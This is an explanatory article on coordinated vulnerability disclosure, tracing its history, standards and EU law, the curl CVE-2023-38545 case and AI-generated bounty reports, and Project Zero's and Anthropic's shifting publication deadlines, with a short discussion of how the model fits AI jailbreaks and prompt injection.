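# Private report, then public advisory: the standard model of vulnerability disclosure and its use in AI bug bounties

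## How private reporting followed by a public advisory works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way to handle a security flaw that an outsider finds in a vendor's software. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch to remove it, and the two agree on a date to make it public. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that everyone who knows about it keeps it secret. On the agreed date, the vendor or the finder publishes an advisory, a notice that identifies the flaw, the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. Many vendors also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports under published rules. Others run a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which also has published rules for reports but doesn't pay for them.

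Security practitioners, standards bodies and legislators call private reporting followed by a public advisory coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). It can be described as "binary disclosure" because the public knows nothing about the flaw until the advisory reveals nearly everything. AI developers have adopted this process for flaws in their models, where some of the conditions that make it work are often missing.

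### The parties

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded group that coordinates disclosure cases, describes five roles in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. A finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. A deployer, such as a hospital's IT department or a phone's owner, installs the fix. A coordinator is a third party who helps when the vendor does not answer, when the reporter and vendor are in dispute, or when many vendors share one flaw. An organisation can hold several roles at once. For example, a cloud provider or a company that hosts its own chatbot is both vendor and deployer, because it runs the software it writes.

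Attackers have no role in the process, but everyone involved acts with them in mind. CERT/CC defines CVD as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while the vendor and deployers deal with the flaw. Users have a claim to know what is wrong with the products they depend on, but a warning without a remedy may help attackers more than users. CERT/CC calls this a "wicked problem", with no formula that minimises harm in every case.

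### From report to advisory

A report must include enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the problem. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, lists the usual contents: a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps or a small demonstration program that reproduce the flaw. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it. Probing someone else's system can break the law, so many vendors offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against research done within their rules. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, says in its *Responsible disclosure policy* that it treats such research as authorised and waives any terms of service that would interfere with it. The promise covers only claims that HiddenLayer controls, so a third party whose data the researcher comes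 across could still sue.

The vendor then acknowledges the report. Without an acknowledgment, the finder cannot tell whether the vendor is slow to respond or will never respond. When HiddenLayer finds a vulnerability, it gives the vendor 15 days to acknowledge the report. If the vendor does not, HiddenLayer publishes after 45 days instead of its normal 60.

The vendor then triages the report, checking that the flaw is real and not already known, and ranking it against other flaws awaiting repair. Some reports omit information an engineer would need to reproduce the problem, as CERT/CC warns, and others describe bugs that are already being fixed. Staff have to spend time on each of these reports before they know whether it is useful.

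The fix tends to take longest, often because the vendor must check that the update breaks nothing else. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris explained that security testing for simple kinds of flaw is very fast, but this wider check is slow because a failure rate of even 1% in testing could affect millions of customers. If a vendor cannot remove a flaw, or cannot do so yet, it may offer a mitigation, a change that makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful.

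Before publication, the flaw normally receives a number in the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each known vulnerability a unique identifier so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Many vendors have authority to number flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC prefers that they do so. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC assigns the number itself when no affected vendor has that authority, when a vendor declines, or when several vendors are involved and they can't quickly settle who should assign it. The number can be assigned during the embargo, but the CVE record, which includes a description of the flaw, becomes public around the time of the advisory. In CERT/CC's sequence, the advisory comes first, then the CVE record, then an entry in the US national vulnerability database.

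The advisory usually credits the finder, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous, and a bounty programme also pays the finder, commonly more for severe flaws. Deployers still have to install the fix, and attackers can use the advisory to locate the flaw from the day it is published, so the risk depends on how quickly deployers act.

### Two public states, and the people in between

CERT/CC's guide describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as "a process, not an event", of which the patch and the advisory are only parts. Knowledge of a flaw spreads in stages. Before publication, CERT/CC may inform the affected vendors, vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable, outside experts, its sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk. Microsoft has a programme for sharing details with makers of antivirus and intrusion-detection software so that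 their products can recognise an attack.

For anyone outside that circle, though, the change is abrupt. A small business running the vulnerable product knows nothing on Monday and can read the advisory on Tuesday. Some approaches make the change a little more gradual. The security research firm Trail of Bits says in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that, for its own findings, it waits 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, which gives users time to install the patch. Moussouris suggested an intermediate step for finders whose vendor doesn't respond. They could publish an early advisory with limited details and some workarounds, but no demonstration of the attack.

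Evidence that attackers are already exploiting a flaw can end the embargo early, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders uninformed. CERT/CC and Microsoft both treat active exploitation as a reason to publish sooner, with or without a patch.

### Full disclosure, silence and the compromise

The two alternatives to CVD were full disclosure and non-disclosure. Full disclosure means giving every detail to everyone, including the vendor, at the same moment. Its supporters wanted to make vendors move faster, and they could also argue that people who know of a danger can at least switch the product off. Non-disclosure means the flaw is never made public. The finder keeps it secret or sells it to someone who will, or the vendor fixes it without telling anyone. This withholds the flaw from attackers who have not found it, but it does nothing about those who have and gives users no reason to update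 quickly.

In the 1990s, the debate over publicly disclosing vulnerabilities took place largely on mailing lists. Bugtraq, which opened in 1993, carried full technical details of flaws, often with working attack code. Many of its contributors argued that vendors ignored private reports, while vendors replied that the posts helped criminals. Both complaints had merit, which is probably why neither side won the debate.

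The lasting compromise was a deadline for publication. On 3 October 2000, Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability handling team, announced on Bugtraq that CERT/CC would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, "regardless of the existence or availability of patches" (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not hand out attack code.

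CERT/CC still uses the same 45-day rule. It tells people who want a shorter limit that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and that less time would not realistically help. Its response to people who would rather keep unfixed flaws quiet is that, in its experience, finders without a responsible route to publication often feel they have no choice but to go public to coerce the vendor. CERT/CC shortens the deadline for serious threats, lengthens it when the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system, and reserves the right not to publish at all. Other organisations have since chosen other periods, and 90 days is common.

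By 2010 the argument was over the term "responsible disclosure", vendors' name for the practice they preferred. Most of them meant telling only the vendor until a patch came out. Microsoft dropped the term that summer, amid a dispute over a published flaw in a Windows help program. Directions on Microsoft's *Disclosure Philosophy Rethought* (2010) describes that dispute as the background to the change. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) also allowed a finder to report to a coordinator or a private reporting service instead of the vendor, and allowed finder and vendor to publish before a patch if attacks had begun. Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* quoted the researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who was glad to see "responsible" go because it made anyone who disagreed with Microsoft irresponsible by definition. He thought the change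 of substance was small, and wanted Microsoft to adopt Google's 60-day limit and its bounties as well.

He had a point about substance, because Microsoft's new definition contained no deadline, and a vendor could still take as long as the finder was willing to wait. Microsoft justified the wait by saying that, in its experience over ten years, exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public. That is plausible, and Microsoft was well placed to see it, but the announcement included no figures and Microsoft had an interest in the conclusion.

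Bounties then gave finders a more direct reason to accept the compromise. Netscape had paid for bug reports as early as 1995. From 2012, platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne ran programmes for other companies, so finders no longer had to search for the right address and vendors were spared much of the paperwork. These programmes commonly pay only if the finder stays silent until the vendor agrees to publication. Finders who once had to choose between emailing a vendor that might not reply and posting to a mailing list could now get money, credit and legal cover if they gave up some control over the publication date.

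### Standards and law

Two international standards describe the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports from outsiders and publish remedies. It is voluntary, offered to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure" (ISO, 2018). According to the summary of the European edition (ISO/IEC, 2020), its guidance on advisories covers the identifier, date, title, overview, affected products and intended audience. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2019) divides into preparation, receipt, verification, remedy development, release and post-release. ISO/IEC 29147 first appeared in 2014 and ISO/IEC 30111 in 2013, and their current editions date from 2018 and 2019 respectively. The draft of 29147 had the word "responsible" in its title until the committee dropped it, as Moussouris noted in 2010.

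Obligation is arriving through the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which governs "products with digital elements", roughly any software or connected device sold in the EU. It arrives in stages. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report two things: flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents. They report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which went live the same day according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). For an exploited flaw the timetable is:

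- an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with the general nature of the flaw and anything users can do about it
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available.

The notification goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which forwards it to the CSIRTs of other member states where the product is sold. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that a serious flaw that nobody has yet exploited does not trigger the duty to notify. The platform's first release also does not accept voluntary reports, so ordinary bug bounty findings are still reported privately.

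Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must have and enforce a CVD policy, provide an address for reports, and publish information about a flaw once they have released a security update for it. These requirements make the two-state model law, including its assumption that an update comes before publication. Manufacturers may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update, if they can justify the delay.

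The reporting rules that already apply follow the model less closely. Under them, some officials learn of an exploited flaw before the public does. If the flaw is also going through a CVD procedure, the receiving CSIRT may delay passing it on until the parties consent to disclosure, and if no remedy exists, the authorities share the information only with those who need it. The manufacturer must also inform affected users after becoming aware of the exploitation. The Act sets no fixed time limit, but a CSIRT may inform users itself if the manufacturer fails to do so in good time.

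The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. It does not cover a website that supports no such product. The Act would therefore seem to cover a hosted AI model used through a phone app, but not the same model used through an ordinary web page.

### What the model takes for granted, and the AI terms

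Applying this disclosure model to AI requires a few terms. A safeguard is a measure to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or adding a separate filter that checks inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, and sometimes across many models. Prompt injection is text from a third party, such as in an email or on a web page, that an AI system reads as data but follows as instructions. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection but is the attacker in a jailbreak. A model has open weights if its developer has published the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. A flaw is any condition that lets an AI system break a safety, security or other policy, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

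Private reporting followed by a public advisory depends on four assumptions. None holds perfectly even for ordinary software, but the security field has a workaround for each.

**One party owns the flaw.** The finder needs to report to somebody who can act. When many products share a flawed component, coordination quickly gets harder as the number of vendors grows, which is much of the reason coordinators exist. Coordinators can still list the affected products. But a jailbreak that works on models from competing companies, each with its own training and filters, may have no single component at fault.

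This process assumes that a fix is possible. CERT/CC's deadline applies whether or not there is a patch, but it is meant to speed one up. If a fix is unlikely within the agreed time, HiddenLayer requires the maintainer to post an advisory with possible mitigations, after which HiddenLayer may share details to help others defend themselves. This situation is the exception for ordinary software, but it may be the norm for an AI model that can be persuaded to break its rules in an indefinite number of ways. In that case, there would be no fix to mark the end of the embargo, and publishing on a deadline would give attackers a method while users had little to install.

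**The fix ends most of the exposure.** It takes time to reach software on customers' own machines, which is why Trail of Bits has a 30-day delay and the EU Act permits a delay. A company that hosts its own model can reach every user with one change on its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot alter or recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the change is only a mitigation, a slightly different input may get around it the next day.

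This model assumes that the flaw stays secret until the advisory is published. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every additional party and every additional week. It also warns of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the flaw while it is still secret: "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." Finding a memory error in a browser takes rare skill and often weeks of work, which gives the vendor some time. Some jailbreaks require only ordinary language and a chat window open to millions of people, so keeping one secret may protect very little.

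## The curl bug bounty: one flaw from private report to advisory

curl is a free program for transferring files over the internet. Other developers build its library, libcurl, into their own products, often without saying so, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and leads it, puts the number of installations at over twenty billion. In October 2023 he and his colleagues fixed a flaw numbered CVE-2023-38545. The project publishes far more about its security work than most vendors do, so an outsider can follow the case almost day by day.

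The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than fits and overwrites the adjacent memory. It affected people who used curl through a SOCKS5 proxy, a server that relays connections, for instance to the anonymity network Tor. An attacker also needed control of a website that the victim's program visited. Stenberg (2023) explained in *how i made a heap overflow in curl* that he had written the faulty code in February 2020 and that the mistake had gone unnoticed for 1,315 days.

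### From the report to the release

On Saturday 30 September 2023 Jay Satiro, a long-standing contributor to curl, reported the flaw through HackerOne, the platform that hosted curl's bounty. Only he and curl's security team could read the report. Stenberg (2023), in *[Daniel's week] October 6, 2023*, recalled that the team quickly saw the report was accurate but took longer to agree on how serious the flaw was. They first discussed rating it critical, then settled on high, one level lower. The flaw had taken hard work to find but was fairly simple to fix, and Satiro wrote the patch himself.

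On Monday 2 October the project told its public mailing list that the next release would come early. Stenberg repeated this on social media and put an alert at the top of most pages of the curl website. wolfSSL, which sells commercial support for curl, posted the warning too. According to wolfSSL's *Severity HIGH security problem to be announced with curl 8.4.0*, the release would come on 11 October at around 06:00 UTC and would fix two flaws, one high and one low in severity, both with CVE numbers. Stenberg said only that the affected versions covered the last several years. A precise range would have helped attackers, who could have compared the first vulnerable version with the one before it.

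On Tuesday 3 October, Stenberg sent the details to a private mailing list for the makers of Linux and BSD distributions, the operating systems through which many people get curl. This let the makers prepare patched packages for the day of the release.

Large companies soon wrote to ask for the same details. Stenberg refused them unless they were on that list or had both a curl support contract and a good reason to know. The rule was easy to apply and limited how many people knew, but it also meant that a company could buy early warning. Stenberg (2023), in *[Daniel's week] October 13, 2023*, thought the requests might have brought him one new customer.

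The patch had still been shared too widely to stay secret. Late on Tuesday 10 October, about ten hours before the release, one of the vendors on the list merged it into a public code repository. Stenberg received so many messages about the leak that he judged it fairly widely known. The security team considered releasing at once but decided against it, because a rushed release might contain a mistake and many users had planned around the announced hour. Two days later, Jacek Migacz of Red Hat, a Linux vendor, took responsibility and apologized to the whole curl community in *Apology for Breaking CVE-2023-38545 Embargo* (Migacz, 2023).

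curl 8.4.0 came out on Wednesday 11 October, eleven days after the report and well inside the 45 days that CERT/CC allows. curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), the advisory, lists the affected versions and credits Satiro with both the report and the patch. It tells users to upgrade or to apply the patch to an older version, and describes two settings to avoid. Stenberg published his own account of the mistake the same day, with a link to the discussion on HackerOne. The advisory was not quite the last word, since a researcher called RyotaK afterwards found another way to misuse the same error, with limited impact, and curl added it to the page.

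Information about the flaw came out in stages before full publication on 11 October. For more than a week, anyone could know that a serious flaw existed and when the fix would arrive. The distributions had the details eight days before their users did, and in the final hours the patch was already on a public server. The early warning carried some risk, because attackers learned from it that several years of curl's code contained something worth looking for, but it also let administrators have staff ready on the right morning. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a library that many companies use without knowing exactly where.

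The exposure also continued after publication. Stenberg (2023), in *[Daniel's week] October 20, 2023* quoted a user asking for help with 7,737 affected machines. Stenberg's own Windows laptop, fully updated, still had a vulnerable version of curl nine days after the release.

### What a bounty pays for

Satiro received $4,660, the largest bounty for a curl flaw up to then. The curl project received another $1,165, or 20% of the total, under the rules of the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software.

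A bounty pays only for a valid result, so someone who studies a program for a month and finds nothing gets nothing. The vendor normally has the final say on severity, which helps determine how much it owes. It therefore has an incentive to rate a flaw as less severe, while the finder has an incentive to rate it as more severe. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, remarked that in curl's experience researchers almost never understate a problem.

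Severity is also partly a matter of judgement. The curl project rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical, and chooses not to use the numerical scores common elsewhere. After the advisory for CVE-2023-38545 appeared, a large company wrote to complain that the "high" rating was too severe because few businesses use SOCKS proxies. A high rating creates urgent work for a company with thousands of machines to update and increases the finder's reward.

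The finder agrees to keep the flaw private until the fix is ready, in return for money, credit and, in many programmes, safe harbor. Safe harbor matters little for curl, because anybody can download it and test it on their own computer. It matters much more for a website or a hosted AI model, where testing means sending unexpected input to somebody else's servers.

Money alone probably doesn't explain why finders keep to the bargain. Satiro was a trusted member of the project, and $4,660 is a small sum for a serious flaw in software with billions of installations. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul and colleagues (2023) collected motives and complaints from 56 hunters, had 159 rate their importance, and interviewed 24. Hunters rated rewards and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, while reputation mattered surprisingly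 little. The most serious problems were with communication, especially unresponsive vendors and disputes over reports. Hunters who volunteer for such a study may differ from those who don't, but the complaint about unresponsive vendors makes sense, because a finder who has promised silence has little leverage over a slow vendor.

curl did better than most on this point. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, put the average time to a first response at under an hour, with a security team of seven people and three or four reports a week.

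### Who decides whether a report becomes public

Publishing the advisory does not automatically publish the original report. On HackerOne, a report starts out private, and either side can ask to make it public once the vendor has closed it. The curl team's policy is to ask as soon as the advisory is out and to remove only sensitive details. Readers can then see how the team reached its severity rating.

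The project also publishes reports that turned out to be wrong. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, listed this among the things he needs from any reporting system, because an open-source project should be as transparent as it can. Outsiders also need to see dismissed reports to notice when a vendor has wrongly dismissed a flaw.

Few companies have the same reasons to publish. Many run private programmes, in which they invite selected hunters and normally require them to keep both their findings and the programme itself confidential. If the flaw is in a service that only the company operates, customers have nothing to install, so the company can repair it without telling them. It then closes the report without writing an advisory. This is the old practice of non-disclosure, except that the company now pays the finder to stay silent permanently. Some AI companies also run their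 jailbreak bounties by invitation.

### Reports written by machines

Open bounties also attract people who hope for easy money, and chatbots made it much easier for them to try. Stenberg recalled in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) that the day before curl 8.4.0 came out, someone reported that the curl project itself had leaked CVE-2023-38545. A vendor did leak the patch late that evening, but the report was unrelated. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had assembled it from old issues and made-up code changes. The report was so confused that the team quickly rejected it.

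By that month, curl had received 401 reports since the bounty began. Of these, 62 had led to CVE records and one more was pending, a success rate of 15.7%. Some of the others had identified ordinary bugs. The rate then fell as false reports multiplied. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 5% of submissions in the first half of that year had identified genuine vulnerabilities. More polished reports also took longer to reject, since a person still had to check each one.

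In January 2026 the curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours, bringing the total since New Year to twenty. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying he ended the bounty to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports. He hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without payment.

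At the start of February, the curl project stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It soon regretted the move because GitHub emailed the full text of each confidential report, with no way to turn this off, and gave the project no way to publish rejected reports. From 1 March, curl took reports through HackerOne again, still without paying for them.

At first the number of reports dropped sharply. Stenberg was cautious about naming a cause, because the money and the familiar address had disappeared at the same time. In the spring the number rose above its earlier level, and most of the reports were now accurate. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg's figures for May, when more than one report arrived each day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

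Stenberg (2026) said in *ignore the slop* that false reports had practically vanished since the spring, although every report of the preceding months showed signs of AI use. The end of the bounty was probably not the main cause, since maintainers of other projects described the same change and Stenberg attributed it mainly to better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Ending the payments may have discouraged some careless reporters, but it did not reduce the team's work for long, and people evidently kept reporting real flaws for free.

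An accurate report takes time to read even when it does not lead to an advisory. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven new reports in a week, and one proved to be a vulnerability. That ratio is close to the one in 2023, though a single week is too short to establish a rate. Several of the recent reports concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, and the team had to read those too.

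By June the maintainers were exhausted. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, on HackerOne or by email. He also postponed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog. Anyone who found a serious flaw in curl that July had to wait up to a month to report it to the project or take it elsewhere. Disclosure guidelines usually treat an unresponsive vendor as negligent, but curl was a responsible vendor that lacked the people to handle more reports.

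The pause gave the team a rest, but the reports kept coming. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described about ten arriving each day for a time in October. In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The project could not just ignore the least serious ones, because if curl refuses a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will assign it.

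Curl therefore began asking finders on 26 October 2026 to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, where anyone can read them before a fix exists. Only high and critical flaws still go through the private channel. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes that more people will share the work and that outsiders will catch incomplete fixes before a release instead of just after it. He admits that open reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw against users, so he limits it to the less severe ones.

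Rediscovery makes that drawback smaller than it would once have been. In the same discussion, which Elektroniktidningen reported, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, told colleagues that embargoes are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else may publish the same flaw the next day. His argument is strongest for flaws that many people are finding at once, and weaker for a flaw like CVE-2023-38545, which went undetected through more than three years of inspection and automated checks, at least with the tools of that time.

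Under the new rules, that flaw would still get a private report, an embargo and a coordinated release because it was rated high. Most others would not, since more than 90% of submissions to curl over the last few years have fallen below that level.

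## Project Zero and Anthropic: deadlines for publishing software flaws

The curl team fixed CVE-2023-38545 within eleven days of the report, without being threatened. Other vendors have been much slower. In 2014 Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors'. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes had taken more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it, with or without a patch.

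Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, adopted its own 90-day deadline for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced, three days apart, that they would move to 30 days, though Anthropic would do so only for serious flaws and Project Zero for everything it reports. Whether the shorter deadline protects users depends on how vendors respond to it and how long a flaw would have stayed secret if it hadn't been published.

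### Why vendors patch too slowly

A vendor that delays a patch saves money, because it doesn't have to take engineers off other work or rush its tests. If attackers use the flaw in the meantime, customers suffer most of the damage. The vendor loses some reputation and perhaps some sales, so it has some reason to hurry, but less than if it had to pay for all the damage.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a body such as CERT/CC can influence when a vendor patches a flaw. A social planner, acting in the public interest, first sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret. The vendor then decides when to release its patch, weighing the cost of faster work against the share of its customers' losses that it will bear itself. The planner can influence the vendor only through the publication date, so it predicts how the vendor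 would respond to each possible period and picks the one with the lowest total cost. In the model, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, and a shorter protected period can bring the patch forward.

A simpler version with invented numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a flaw causes 1 unit of damage a day while it is secret, because a few attackers may already know about it, and 5 units a day while it is public and unpatched. Damage after the patch counts as zero. Then:

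damage = 1 × (days secret and unpatched) + 5 × (days public and unpatched)

The vendor needs 180 days at its normal pace. It could finish in 85 days at an extra cost of 30 units, and it bears a tenth of the damage.

| | Damage if the patch takes 180 days | Damage if it takes 85 days | Vendor's own saving from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 180 | 85 | 9.5 |
| Publication on day 90 | 540 | 85 | 45.5 |

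Without a deadline, the vendor would spend 30 units on hurrying to save 9.5, so it takes the full 180 days. With a deadline, hurrying saves it 45.5 units, so the expense is worthwhile. Damage falls from 180 to 85, and the details are never published before the patch.

The same deadline does harm if the vendor can't meet it. If the patch takes 120 days whatever the vendor spends, the damage would be 120 units if the flaw stays secret until then and 240 if it is published on day 90. If nobody can ever patch the flaw, as with many jailbreaks, the damage after publication continues indefinitely.

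The value of secrecy also depends on how easily attackers can find flaws for themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also discloses the flaw. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. Project Zero and Anthropic now make a similar argument about AI.

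### Do vendors respond to deadlines?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from two papers by Arora, Krishnan and the same two colleagues, the conference paper *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006) and *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). The 2006 paper combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security news and data site. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones, and vendors patched severe flaws sooner.

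The flaws were not randomly assigned to be kept secret or made public, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long flaws in the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and found that the curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. A raw plot and a statistical model can disagree if, for example, finders tend to keep the most severe flaws private and vendors fix those first anyway. The estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences. It also measures the effect of actually publicizing a flaw, whereas a deadline works mostly by threatening to do so.

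Project Zero's own records come closer to testing whether the threat works. By 29 July 2025 it had put 2,131 flaws on a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. Since 13 February 2015 the team has also offered a 14-day grace period to vendors whose patch is nearly ready. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, a success rate of 96.9%. Project Zero published the other 60 unfixed.

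Without the grace period, vendors would have fixed 84.5% of the flaws by the deadline. Of the 298 flaws still open on day 90, they fixed four in five within the next two weeks. Vendors seem to work towards the deadline, but the pattern is partly a result of the rule itself, because Project Zero grants the extra days only to vendors that commit to finishing within them.

These rates have no control group. The closest substitutes are the team's comparison with its researchers' earlier experience and two examples of vendors, one that responded 40% faster over seven years and one that doubled how often it issued security updates. Project Zero acknowledged that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported. The team argued that more finders should set deadlines, so that vendors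 would rank flaws by impact and hire enough people to fix them all. This assumes that vendors can hire, but many open-source projects cannot.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In the numerical example, the damage from a secret flaw depends on how many attackers know about it. Nobody can observe that number directly, so researchers have looked for flaws that more than one person found independently. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. They estimated that at least two people independently found between 15% and 20% of the flaws within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

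Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reached a much lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They studied about 200 flaws for which a private group had working attacks, and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of such a collection in a year.

The two estimates cover different kinds of flaws. People who report to vendors often search the same popular products with similar tools, so they find some of the same flaws. A group that collects attacks for its own use wants flaws that will stay hidden, and it keeps the ones that do. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. Even at the higher estimate, though, most flaws had only one known finder throughout a 90-day embargo.

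AI tools have probably raised the rediscovery rate since then. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reported 15 times as many duplicate submissions to the company's bug bounty as in 2023. The total number of reports may also have risen sharply, so this figure doesn't show how much the rediscovery rate has changed. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

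The Decoder also described a case in which rediscovery ended an embargo. Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributions to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Unlike with curl's embargo, nobody inside this one made a mistake, but within hours other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

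### Project Zero's rules, from 90 days to 30

At first, Project Zero published the details of a flaw when the patch came out or on day 90, whichever was earlier. A vendor that finished a patch early therefore gave its customers no extra time to install it before the details appeared. For flaws reported from January 2020, the team switched to a full 90 days regardless of when the fix arrived, as Security Magazine reported at the time. Under that rule, a fix released on day 20 would leave customers 70 days to install it.

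That did not work as well as the team had hoped. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days*, Tim Willis, who managed Project Zero, said in 2021 that the team had seen no significant change in how long vendors took to develop patches. Vendors also still worried that the details would come out before most users had updated. The team replaced the rule with "90+30", which separated the time for writing a patch from the time for installing it. If a vendor released its patch within 90 days, the details came out 30 days after the patch. If it missed the limit, they came out on day 90, or on day 120 if it released the patch during the grace period. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 83, with the details published on day 113.

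In July 2025, Willis announced that Project Zero would begin naming the affected vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire. It would still withhold the technical details. The notice was for companies that build other firms' components into their own products. For example, a chip maker may have fixed a driver, but the phone makers that use it may not yet have included the fix in an update.

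Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought a notice that omitted the flaw's severity could easily cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. The fixed rule limits that advantage somewhat, since Google can't give a rival less time than anyone else, but the team still chooses which products to examine.

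On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped its 90+30 policy. Under its new policy, "Full X", it publishes each flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), X is 90 at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The table applies each rule to three flaws that the vendor fixes 20, 50 and 85 days after the report.

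| Rule | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 50 | Fix on day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix or 90 days, whichever is earlier (to 2019) | public on day 20 | day 50 | day 85 |
| Full 90 (2020, and again from November 2026) | day 90 | day 90 | day 90 |
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | day 50 | day 80 | day 115 |
| Full 60 (from February 2027) | day 60 | day 60 | day 60, 25 days before the fix |
| Full 30 (from January 2028) | day 30 | day 30, 20 days before the fix | day 30, 55 days before the fix |

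Under the original rule and 90+30, the publication date for all three flaws depended on when the patch was released, and the deadline mattered only to vendors that missed it. Under Full X, the deadline always determines the publication date. With a 90-day deadline, the vendor that finishes on day 85 is hurt most, because its users get five days to install the patch instead of 30. With a 30-day deadline, two of the three flaws become public before a patch is available.

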